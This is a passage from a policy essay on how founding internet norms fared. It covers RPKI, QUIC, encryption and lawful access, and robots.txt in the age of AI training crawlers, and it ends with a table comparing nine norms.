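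RPKI guards against false announcements of which addresses a network can reach. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube in Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. The announcement spread abroad and took the site offline for much of the world. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce the block, and other networks can reject announcements that contradict the statement. RPKI checks only the origin of a route, not the path the traffic takes.

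The costs and benefits of adoption differ for HTTPS, IPv6 and RPKI. A site that adopted HTTPS after 2015 paid almost nothing and spared its visitors a warning, whatever other sites did. A network that adopts IPv6 pays to run two systems for as long as others stay on IPv4. IPv6 also fits awkwardly in a list of security measures, because it mainly addresses the shortage of IP addresses. With RPKI, the holder of the addresses benefits only if other networks check the statements, though a few very large networks can protect a great many users by doing so.

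DNSSEC has the weakest incentives. A domain's owner gains little by signing unless resolvers check the signatures, and resolver operators gain little by checking while few domains are signed. A mistake in the signatures can make the whole domain unreachable for anyone whose resolver checks them. HTTPS already protects web users against most false DNS answers, since an impostor's server won't have a valid certificate. No browser shows a warning for an unsigned domain.

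This week's events show how much it matters who controls the default. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The next day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Mozilla is dropping it too.

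The reason Chrome is dropping the P-256 curve isn't fully public. *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than designed. But the NSA had left the curve off its approved list since 2015, so Google may simply be following that list.

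By Hurst's count, authorities with P-256 keys issued about a quarter of the web's unexpired certificates. Nearly all of those certificates will expire before the deadline anyway, so most site owners will notice nothing. The managers of the DNS root plan to create its first P-256 key on 30 April 2027, according to *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026). They wrote that plan before the warning and may well change it, but nobody can impose a fifteen-week deadline on the DNS.

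### QUIC

HTTPS uses TLS to protect the contents of a TCP connection, but TCP's header remains readable, including the sequence numbers, the acknowledgments and the flag that ends the connection. A middlebox can still strip out an unfamiliar TCP option, as Honda's group found, or forge a packet that ends the connection, as Comcast did.

QUIC, which Google began testing in Chrome in 2013 and the IETF standardised in 2021, encrypts most of those details. It runs on top of UDP, an old protocol that adds little more than port numbers to a packet, because many middleboxes let UDP through but discard transport protocols they don't recognise. Besides the UDP header, a device on the path sees only a few flags and a connection identifier. It can't read the acknowledgments, and without the keys it can't forge a message that closes an established connection. Engineers remain free to change the encrypted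 fields because middleboxes can't come to depend on fields they can't read. An operator can still block QUIC, as Iran has done, and browsers then fall back to TCP.

Network operators complained that they needed the readable fields to find faults, since acknowledgments show where packets go missing and how long a round trip takes. After long debate, the IETF group allowed one optional bit that flips once per round trip, so that an observer can measure delay, but it provided no equivalent for measuring packet loss.

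A broader objection is that QUIC favours large browser and content companies. Google could test it on a huge scale because it owned both Chrome and YouTube, whereas a small company with a better idea doesn't own both a popular browser and a popular site. Once connections are encrypted, Google can still see activity on its own services, but access providers and independent researchers see much less. Many encrypted connections also end at a company such as Cloudflare, which decrypts the requests it relays and so can read traffic for a large share of popular sites.

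The objection is right about who gained, but leaving the header readable would have let network operators observe the connection too, without reducing what Google knows. Google also gave up control of the design. The IETF group changed it substantially, replacing Google's own encryption with TLS, and anyone may now implement the result. QUIC restored the part of the end-to-end norm that kept the network from interfering with communication between endpoints, but it did not change how few companies run those endpoints.

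### Wiretapping and lawful access

Engineers had been refusing to build in government access since well before Snowden. In August 1996 the IAB and the IESG published RFC 1984, which opposed export limits on strong encryption and schemes that would make users deposit their keys with a third party. In May 2000, in RFC 2804, they announced that the IETF would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. Vermeer describes one US request that was refused on the grounds that granting it would "harm network security", increase crime, reduce privacy, hold back innovation and impose costs on developers.

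In 1979, after attempts to restrict academic research on cryptography had failed, the NSA discussed its concerns publicly with universities and persuaded them to agree to a limited form of review. That consensus broke down as banks and online shops came to need encryption and companies felt shut out of the decisions. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition until around 2000, when it dismantled most of the export controls. By then, software makers had built in a weak "export-grade" option, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick browsers and servers into using it.

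HTTPS is no longer much in dispute, because police can take a court order to the website. Governments object mainly to end-to-end encryption between users, as in WhatsApp and Signal, where the company that carries the messages has no key to hand over. They argue that judges can authorise house searches and phone taps, and that companies should not be able to put a whole category of evidence beyond any warrant. Services that can't read messages also can't scan them for images of child abuse. It is also reasonable to ask why engineers should settle this question in a democracy.

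The technical reply is that nobody knows how to build an entrance that only authorised people can use. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. The breach is strong evidence against keeping access to everyone's messages in one place, but weaker evidence against targeted methods, such as hacking a single suspect's phone, which police already use and which leave other people's encryption intact.

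Neither side has won. In July 2026 the European Parliament agreed to let platforms keep voluntarily scanning private messages for child abuse but wanted to exclude encrypted communications, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. Two weeks after that vote, Euronews reported the extension in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). In the United States, Mullin (2026) warns in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* that the annual defence bill may include the STOP CSAM Act, a bill against child abuse material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation considers the act a threat to encrypted messaging.

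Britain went further in January 2025, when it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. The order covered users worldwide, according to an account that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*. Rather than build that access, Apple stopped offering new British users backups to which it holds no key, so that it could answer warrants for their data in the ordinary way.

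The government dropped that order after months of negotiation with Washington and later issued another, limited to British customers. On 19 November 2026 a tribunal made it admit that such an order exists, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. A trial on the merits is not expected until 2027. Britons who had already turned the feature on still have it for now. Apple can't switch it off for them because their own devices hold the keys. The company has said it will give them a period to do it themselves.

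## The voluntary rule for web crawlers and the demand for AI training data

Encryption protects a web page in transit, but it doesn't limit what a visitor does with the page after receiving it, and many visitors are programs. A crawler is a program that fetches a page and then the pages it links to. Search engines have always depended on crawlers, and AI developers now use them to collect text for training their models. Since 1994 the main rule for crawlers has been robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not fetch.

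### How a site states its wishes

In 1993 and 1994 some crawlers fetched pages so fast that servers couldn't cope. Others got lost in endless chains of automatically generated pages, or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. Martijn Koster, who ran one of the overwhelmed sites, proposed a voluntary rule for crawlers and worked out the details with other crawler authors on a mailing list. Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* on 3 July that most crawlers in operation already followed the rule or soon would.

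The remedy cost site owners almost nothing. As Koster (1996) explained in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, the design goals ruled out special network protocols and any change to browsers or servers. They also left nobody in a position to compel a crawler. The standard itself, The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), describes the rule as a facility that most crawler authors offer the web, "not enforced by anybody". A short file might look like this:

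```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A crawler first reads the file and looks for a group of rules under its own name. Suppose Googlebot, Google's search crawler, is about to fetch /drafts/plan.html. No group names it, so it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which covers all other crawlers, and skips the page. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, has its own group and ignores the general one. Both of its rules match the start of /press/launch.html, but the longer one applies, so GPTBot may fetch that page. It may not fetch anything outside /press/.

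These matching rules come from *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, which the IETF published in September 2022. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) explains that the company took the convention to the IETF because developers had interpreted it somewhat differently for 25 years. The RFC made the rule more precise but no more binding. It states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and warns that listing a private page in the file makes its location public.

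### Pages in exchange for visitors

Search companies had good reasons to comply with robots.txt. A crawler that ignored the file risked being blocked by site owners. Most owners wanted to appear in search results, which brought them readers, so they let search engines copy their pages.

AI training offers sites no such return, because a model that has learned from a page can answer a reader's question without sending the reader to the site. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a September 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies, where several participants made this point and some called AI hostile to publishers.

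AI answers also reduce the traffic that search engines send to websites. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a payment protocol, cites a study in which users clicked an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. The study identified which searches had shown a summary by running them again later, so it may have misclassified some.

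Cloudflare tracks crawlers on its customers' sites and counts how many pages each company fetches for every visitor it sends back. Cloudflare's chief executive said in May 2025 that Google's figure had risen from two to fifteen in ten years, according to PPC Land's *crawl to referral ratio*. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, gives far higher figures for AI companies, with 484 pages per visitor for Anthropic, 782 for OpenAI and 4,049 for the AI search company Perplexity.

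These ratios fluctuate too much to rank the AI companies. In January 2026 Anthropic's was 47,778 and Perplexity's was 111. A year earlier Anthropic's had been 286,000, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. OpenAI's more than doubled during 2026, mostly because links in ChatGPT stopped sending referral information, so real visits went uncounted. The companies that measure the ratios also have an interest in the result. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, and its *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights* calls the ratio "fundamentally unfair". SEOmator sells services to sites that want AI systems to cite them. Still, the gap between these AI companies and a search engine is much too large to be explained by missing referrals alone.

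### Withdrawn consent

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how site owners reacted in the first years of the AI boom. The researchers studied 14,000 domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of web text that developers use for training. About 4,000 of the domains were the largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. They used the Internet Archive's old copies to recover each site's robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. They then calculated how much of the text came from domains that completely barred at least one crawler run by any of five AI developers, Common Crawl (a non-profit whose copies of the web many developers train on) or the Internet Archive.

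The share of all the text that was restricted rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among the news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began right after OpenAI and Google published names that sites could use to refuse AI training.

A domain counted as restricted if it banned even one crawler, so much of this text remained open to other developers. Among C4's largest sources, sites barred OpenAI from 25.9% of the text, Anthropic from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. Site owners had to list crawlers by name, and they tended to list the ones they had heard of. Sites' terms of service, which can forbid particular uses of the content as well as particular crawlers, often contradicted their robots.txt files.

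More recent counts cover different sites, so they can't be used to extend that trend. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) examined the 10,000 most popular sites and could retrieve robots.txt from 6,368. Of those, 16.8% barred GPTBot, but only 6.7% barred the crawler that OpenAI uses for search. Many owners evidently still want the old exchange. AnswerIndex had first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it counted sites that refused to provide robots.txt as barring all crawlers. Under RFC 9309, crawlers may fetch anything from a site that refuses to provide the file.

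Some publishers now bar crawlers by default instead of allowing them. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, barred all crawlers except those on a list of more than 60. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the list includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now bar crawlers by default. A Dow Jones executive described the change as a message to companies to negotiate, and said "the old norms are no longer working".

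### Whether crawlers comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tested whether crawlers complied with robots.txt files on 36 websites at Duke University over 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of the file, each for two weeks, and compared how crawlers behaved. They also recorded how often 130 self-identified crawlers requested the file.

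Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Crawlers for search engine optimisation, which gather data on how sites rank, complied most often, and ordinary search engine crawlers were among the least compliant. AI assistants and crawlers collecting AI data fell in between, while AI search crawlers rarely checked the robots.txt file. Some apparent breaches came from impostors using another crawler's name. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier test on a single site that found better compliance. Six of the seven AI crawlers that visited followed the file, as their operators had promised. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, had made no such promise, and its crawler ignored the file.

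*Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 15% of AI fetchers in Europe ignored robots.txt. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that, across some 50 publishers' properties over 30 days, only 0.15% of about a billion requests from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were for robots.txt. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because it amounts to roughly 1,000 requests for the file per property per day, and RFC 9309 lets a crawler reuse its copy for 24 hours. The figure can't show whether the crawlers obeyed the file.

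In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers on sites that had barred it. Perplexity disputed this. Disguise would at least suggest that a company knew others expected it to respect such bans. OpenAI acted more openly in December 2025, when it removed the promise to follow robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, the program that opens a page when someone asks ChatGPT to.

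### Fair use and the user's agent

OpenAI reasoned that fetching a page at a user's request isn't automatic crawling. A person who opens a page in a browser doesn't check robots.txt, and on this view an assistant is another kind of browser. Koster's text partly supports this argument, since it defines robots as programs that work through many pages by following links. The end-to-end principle supports it too, because users would be choosing the software at their own endpoint. But an assistant answering one question may open dozens of pages, and the site gets no reader who might subscribe or see an advertisement. Anthropic, by contrast, committed all three of its crawlers to robots.txt in February 2026, including the one that acts for users, according to PPC Land's *cloudflare blocks opaque ai crawlers from sites that disallow training*.

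AI developers defend their use of training data as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They argue that a model learns patterns from text and doesn't republish it, so honouring an opt-out is voluntary. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco partly agreed. One held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had too little evidence of harm to their market, but added that in many cases such training would be illegal. Both cases concerned books, so neither settled whether developers may train on a website's content after its owner has opted out.

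In December 2025, a New York judge dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI broke the law against circumventing access controls by ignoring robots.txt. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

European law gives a website's opt-out more weight. A 2019 directive allows anyone with lawful access to copy text for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right, and for online material the reservation should be machine-readable. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to following machine-readable preferences. In Britain, a competition-law requirement that took legal force on 3 December 2026 obliges Google to give publishers some control over AI uses of their pages. Blocking Google's search crawler, which also supplies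 its AI summaries, would remove a site from search.

### The search for a common vocabulary

Robots.txt lets a site owner specify who may fetch a page but not what they may do with it. In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to create a way to specify permitted uses. One of its drafts defines categories of use, and another describes how to attach a preference to a page. The group decided not to build any means of enforcement.

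The IETF AIPREF Working Group has made slow progress. It tried to finalise its drafts but failed to reach consensus, and in March 2026 its chairs proposed dropping the most contentious terms. The group then missed its August 2026 target for a standard. That month's draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *AI Preference Vocabulary*, carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, reports that the group has nearly settled definitions of "AI training" and "search" but still disagrees about uses after training, such as looking up pages to answer a question.

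On 30 October four companies went ahead with a training preference signal without waiting. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley proposed a robots.txt name that stands for a purpose instead of a crawler. A site owner writes a group for "__usage_ai-training" with the usual Allow and Disallow lines. Kelley works for Anthropic, which is already introducing support. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to honour the signal "in the coming months". Google plans to do so in 2027, and Microsoft has also committed to it, but Meta has not.

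The signal spares owners from keeping up with an ever-longer list of crawlers, but it keeps the default that the companies want. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that even a site with a rule barring all crawlers has expressed no shared preference about training until it adds the new group. The signal also doesn't cover text that companies buy from other scrapers. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, called backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it "the antithesis" of the standards process. Cooper notes that an individual draft has no formal standing, but expects that this one could become the standard in practice.

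Browser makers ignored the IETF's rule on cookies, whereas these companies have chosen the rule they will follow, and the IETF may end up documenting it.

### Blocking and payment

Nottingham and Krishnan report that some publishers began blocking crawlers instead of asking them to stay away, because there was no way to monitor compliance. In December 2024 Cloudflare introduced a tool that turns a customer's robots.txt into firewall rules, according to PPC Land's *czech publishers get new robots txt shield against ai scrapers*. A crawler that ignores the file receives an error instead of the page.

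In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site's owner set a price per request. When a registered crawler asks for a page, Cloudflare returns the price with the rarely used HTTP status code 402, and the crawler can repeat its request with an agreement to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner. Crawlers sign their requests cryptographically so that an impostor can't run up someone else's bill. Really Simple Licensing, a rival approach from a group of publishers and web companies, puts licence terms in robots.txt.

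The case for such enforcement is strong for small sites. Deck cites a company that tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, more than any hobbyist could keep track of. Site owners also choose to use Cloudflare, so the service meets Clark and Blumenthal's test of trust. If owners could not refuse crawlers, more of them would put their pages behind a login or a paywall, and human readers would lose access too.

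But blocking also affects crawlers unconnected to AI companies. Participants at the 2024 workshop feared "locking down the Web", and by May 2026 more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Internet Archive's access to their pages. Longpre and colleagues, whose own study depended on that archive, expected the restrictions to hurt academic and non-commercial work as well as commercial AI. Large developers can buy licences, but a student building a search engine, as students did in the 1990s, would have to persuade each publisher to allow their crawler or satisfy the few companies that decide which crawlers are legitimate.

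When intermediaries enforce crawler rules, more of the web stays open to people but closes to unfamiliar programs. How much closes to those programs depends mainly on default settings. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025, and it adds its own statement of preferences to the robots.txt files it manages, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026). Site owners can change these settings, but most never will if they behave as browser users did with cookies.

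## Competing explanations of why the norms weakened

For almost thirty years, robots.txt worked as a polite request. It began to fail when AI developers wanted pages but gave their owners nothing in return. Perhaps Koster should have written rules about reuse in 1994, while one mailing list could still settle the matter. Perhaps a request without a penalty was bound to fail once ignoring it became profitable, or perhaps the money moved from search to AI. Leaving the web open to any program may also have made abuse likely, or the rule may never have been more than an understanding among a few crawler authors. People have proposed a version of each explanation for the internet as a whole, and the other cases help to distinguish between them.

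### Timing

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control". When a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its social effects. By the time they see the effects, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." His example was the car, which engineers could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could anticipate the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that change becomes harder later because groups form around a technology and come to have an interest in keeping it.

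If timing matters most, norms that engineers settled before commercial traffic arrived should have lasted better than later ones. *Instability and internet design* (Braman, 2016) gives this some support. Braman read almost 750 RFCs from 1969 to 1979 and found that that decade's decisions and norms set the path for what followed. Domain names show how an early oversight can cause problems later. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) points out that the same names identify machines and express trademarks. It says that, in retrospect, designers might have predicted the fights over trademarks and used separate names for machines and mailboxes. Everyone's addresses already depended on the existing names by the time companies were suing each other.

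But the engineers foresaw more than Collingridge's dilemma implies. Postel described junk mail in 1975, and Holtman saw the danger of third-party cookies before the IETF settled its cookie standard. With cookies, at least, the engineers knew enough to act but lacked the power. Some late changes also succeeded, including the spread of HTTPS after 2015.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that Collingridge found a true dilemma. Collingridge himself still thought control was possible, and he advised people to choose technologies that remain easy to correct instead of trying to predict better. That advice helps explain why HTTPS, which a site can adopt on its own, succeeded late while IPv6 adoption still lags. Late changes are hardest in the parts of the system that everyone has to change together.

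### Enforcement

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Software is harder to disobey than law because it can prevent an action instead of punishing it afterwards. On this view, a norm lasts as long as code, a default setting or self-interest keeps people to it, because goodwill is not enough once breaking the norm becomes profitable. That would explain why Do Not Track and robots.txt, which rely on voluntary compliance, fared worse than encryption.

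Writing as designers, Clark and colleagues said that the internet's builders had shared a purpose but that its users, companies and governments no longer did. These groups kept adapting the technology against one another, a process the paper calls a "tussle". One way to protect the end-to-end principle would be to require every device in the network to reveal any limits it imposes, but nobody could enforce this, "so it becomes a courtesy, not a real requirement".

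They considered encryption the ultimate defence, because no rule can stop a device from reading whatever is visible in a packet. They foresaw that a network might respond by refusing to carry encrypted traffic. They expected competition to restrain a commercial provider in the United States from doing this, but thought a conservative government with a monopoly provider might refuse. Iran's blocking of QUIC more than twenty years later comes close to that scenario. They argued that even if a government blocked encrypted traffic, encryption would at least have forced it to be explicit about its policy.

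A design that works can still fail if deploying it is not in companies' interest. In the 1990s engineers developed ways to request better treatment for a packet, which would have helped internet telephone calls, but access providers never offered this as a general service. Clark and colleagues suggest that providers would have had to pay for new equipment with no assurance of extra revenue, and that users had no way to direct their traffic towards a provider that honoured the requests, so providers faced no competitive pressure to invest. A provider could earn more by turning the feature on only for its own telephone service and charging monopoly prices.

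This explanation is incomplete because code enforces whatever its owner prefers. Netscape's default enforced the opposite of the norm the IETF had written down, so we still need to explain why the people in charge of the software wanted that result. Technical rules can also be easy to evade. TCP's checksum covers a packet's addresses, so a packet with an altered address should fail the check when it arrives, but address translators just recalculate the checksum. And some norms have needed hardly any code. A few reprimands in 1978 helped keep advertising off the network for years, and the IETF still works on public mailing lists that anyone may join.

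Clark and colleagues warned that "rigid designs will be broken". Rather than building every norm into the protocols, they preferred designs that let the outcome differ from place to place and give users a choice, as email does by letting people pick their mail server.

### Economics

Most people who could choose their own mail server chose one of a few. Tim Wu argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that the telephone, radio and film industries all began open, and often amateur, and came to be controlled by one company or a handful. If large producers have lower costs and larger networks attract more users, an industry should become concentrated whatever its founders believed, even if it uses open standards and nobody attacks the norm of openness.

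Providers also have reasons to dislike openness. Clark and colleagues observed that for providers it usually means competition, which requires costly investment and keeps profits low. Providers can avoid this competition through proprietary interfaces or through vertical integration, selling the connection together with the services that run over it. In 2002 there were almost 6,000 dial-up providers. Their pessimistic forecast, that within five years the average household would be choosing between its telephone company and its cable company, proved about right for many American homes.

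The engineers had contributed to this result. Some people had called for the internet to let customers choose their long-distance carrier, as US telephone customers could. The engineers thought this unnecessary because they expected plenty of local providers to compete, so a dissatisfied customer could switch to another. That competitive local market then disappeared.

Returns to scale explain the concentration of email and content delivery well. They don't explain why Iran cut off its population from the internet, or why address translation spread, which happened because addresses were scarce. Email hosting is far more concentrated in Estonia than in Slovakia despite similar economics, so law and history must account for some of the gap. Even in Wu's account, regulators played a large part in creating the old monopolies. Concentration also hasn't always hurt the founding norms, since HTTPS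 spread quickly partly because so few companies make browsers.

Fear of malicious software can also lead customers to choose closed products. Jonathan Zittrain, another legal scholar, argued in *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It* (2008) that computers that can run anyone's program will also run malicious ones. He expected worried users to accept devices whose makers decide which software may run. Apple opened its iPhone app store on those terms the same year.

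### Self-undermining openness

By Zittrain's argument, the founders were partly responsible, because their network carried anything from senders it could not identify, and this helped create demand for restrictions on it. Open email, for example, led to spam, and then to filters that favoured the largest providers. Clark and colleagues called the loss of trust among users one of the internet's most profound and irreversible changes. They described the firewalls that followed as "a total reversal of the Internet philosophy" but conceded that most users do not long for a perfectly transparent network.

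The same thing happened in governance. Milton Mueller told Hendrix that the computer scientists who ran the domain name system were good people and highly competent, but that they were making policy about markets and trademarks. ICANN inherited their informality without the trust they had enjoyed. For years it offered working groups, review committees and comment periods instead of accountability. This neglect of accountability gave the US government a reason to keep its authority over the root, even though the community had wanted to avoid state control.

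Abuse also gave governments a respectable reason to filter. Deibert and Rohozinski, who study internet censorship, write that states no longer fear becoming pariahs for openly declaring that they will control the network. They say that terrorism, child pornography and cybersecurity serve as convenient justifications, and that some European democracies were helping, perhaps unintentionally, to normalize political filtering.

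If the norms weakened because openness invited abuse, restrictions should have followed abuses. They often did, but not always. China ordered all international traffic through official gateways in 1996, when few Chinese people had been online long enough to abuse the network. Iran's government shut down the network in January 2026 because protesters were using it much as its designers intended.

Junk faxes are also hard for this explanation to account for. Advertisers abused the telephone network even though it was formal and regulated. Congress then banned junk faxes without putting any private company in charge of everyone's faxes. Open email clearly needed some defence against spam, but it doesn't follow that the defence had to put a few companies in control.

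### A founding myth

All four explanations assume that the norms were once strong, which the historian Andrew Russell doubts. His IEEE Spectrum article *OSI* describes how Vint Cerf first tried to get an open international agreement. Cerf chaired a working group of American, British and French researchers that settled on a common protocol in 1975 and submitted it to the telephone administrations' standards committee. The committee rejected it as too risky. Discouraged, Cerf resigned as chair and joined ARPA, where he and Bob Kahn could develop TCP/IP in "an environment they could control: the small community of ARPA contractors".

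Public money then helped TCP/IP win. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, so anyone could implement it for free. Companies that wanted to use OSI had to buy the standards on paper, one copy at a time. In *Technology Historian Crushes Internet Myths*, an interview with Horgan, Russell called the early internet's development "autocratic design" under "arm-twisting Defense Department managers". The title of Russell (2014), *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, shows that he does not mean this only as criticism.

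According to Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost all governments outside the United States actively opposed adopting the internet in its early years, because they saw it as a non-standard American technology and preferred the OSI standards. The engineers had a free hand mainly in the United States, where the government funded their work.

Sandra Braman's work challenges the idea that the founders were doing purely technical work. In her account, the designers were the internet's policy-makers from the first decade. *Internet Designers as Policy-Makers* (Braman, 2017), which covers RFCs up to 1999, describes their basic design criteria as constitutional principles. If she is right, the system was already political when commercial traffic brought in people who had played no part in the earlier choices.

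On this explanation, much of the apparent decline comes from comparing the present with an idealised past. If that is right, we would expect breaches from the beginning, and there were some, such as Postel's private decisions about who should run a country's domain. We would also expect the norms to weaken wherever American support ended.

Crocker, who took part in the early work, replied to Russell's argument in April 2026. He wrote that central funding does not automatically mean central decision-making. He admits that the funders sometimes intervened at important moments, but says the daily work consisted of getting very independent people to agree. Anyone could read the specifications as the engineers wrote them, and from about 1987 anyone could take part, whereas OSI charged for its documents and tightly restricted participation. Crocker is defending his own community, but Russell agrees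 with him about the price of the documents. Mueller also thinks it has become too easy to scoff at the idea of an independent internet. He says of ICANN, "We did create this new institution", and it has kept its independence for the ten years since American oversight ended.

Russell's history is a good reason to distrust claims about how much the norms have weakened, but it can't explain changes that researchers have measured since. For example, the share of popular domains that run their own mail servers halved between 2016 and 2026.

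### When norms die

The political scientists Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, used six case studies of norms among states to examine what happens when a norm's challengers are stronger than its defenders. They found that a precise norm dies if its surroundings are changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower scope.

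How precisely a norm was worded seems to have affected whether it lasted on the internet. Carpenter's rule that a packet's addresses must not change in transit was unambiguous, and home routers now break it routinely. "Multistakeholder governance" was vague enough for governments and engineers to endorse the same text in 2005 and again in 2025. Conditions were not stable over those twenty years, so vagueness may protect a norm in more circumstances than the theory predicts, though people who agree on a phrase may agree on little else.

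Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argued that disputes over how a norm applies are less dangerous to it than disputes over whether it should bind anyone. In their examples, arguments about how to apply the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities tended to strengthen that norm, while the dispute over commercial whaling shifted to the ban itself and weakened it. Zimmermann and colleagues later studied what causes such shifts. In four contemporary cases, they found the cause was a belief that the institution in charge had unfair procedures. In two historical cases, privateering and the slave trade, the relative power of the challengers mattered.

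The dispute over the DNS root resembles the contemporary cases. Other governments objected mainly to the United States' special position, and their argument became much weaker once it gave that position up. The dispute over cookies is closer to the historical cases, because the browser makers' power mattered more than the advertising networks' complaints about procedure.

Percy and Sandholtz argue that a norm that appears to be declining sometimes returns in modified form, so the decline that both explanations describe may not be final. The IETF's cookie rule, for example, returned in Safari and Firefox some twenty years after most browsers had ignored it. A norm can also gain a rival without disappearing. *Shaping of Cyber Norms* (2018) reports that norms favouring state control of online information had won varying levels of acceptance, even among democracies, but still faced strong resistance.

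### The cases compared

The table compares nine norms on four conditions that these explanations treat as important. "Paying parties" are the customers, advertisers and companies that fund the service.

| Norm | Adopted early | Technical enforcement | Suits paying parties | Available sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks don't interfere with traffic | Yes | None until encryption | Partly | US neutrality rules, on and off | Weakened, then partly restored |
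| Web traffic is encrypted | No | Yes | Yes | Browser warnings | Recovered |
| Third-party cookies are off by default | No | Only if the browser maker agrees | No for Google, yes for Apple | None | Failed, then revived in some browsers |
| No unsolicited bulk email | Yes | None until filters | No | Reprimands, later blocklists | Broke down after 1994 |
| Many independent mail hosts | Yes | None | No | None | Weakened, though protocols stay open |
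| Standards are made in the open | Yes | None | Mostly | Leaders can lose their posts | Survived |
| No state controls the DNS root | Yes | Partial, since operators can reject a root file | Mostly | Removal of ICANN's board, since 2016 | Recovered in a new form |
| Traffic crosses borders freely | Yes | Little | Mostly | Courts or protests, in some countries | Weakened in many countries |
| Crawlers obey robots.txt | Yes | None until blocking | For search, not for AI training | Blocking | Weakening |

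Early adoption is a poor predictor of which norms lasted. Seven of the nine norms were in place early, and five of those weakened. Encryption came late and did better than every early norm except open standards-making.

The interests of those who pay for the internet fit the results better. The three healthiest norms all suited them at least fairly well. The best single comparison is cookies, where Apple and Google had the same technology and standard but earned their money differently and chose opposite defaults. Cross-border traffic is the exception. Governments order shutdowns even though they are expensive for almost everyone who pays for the internet, so commercial interests seem to protect a norm much better against companies than against states.

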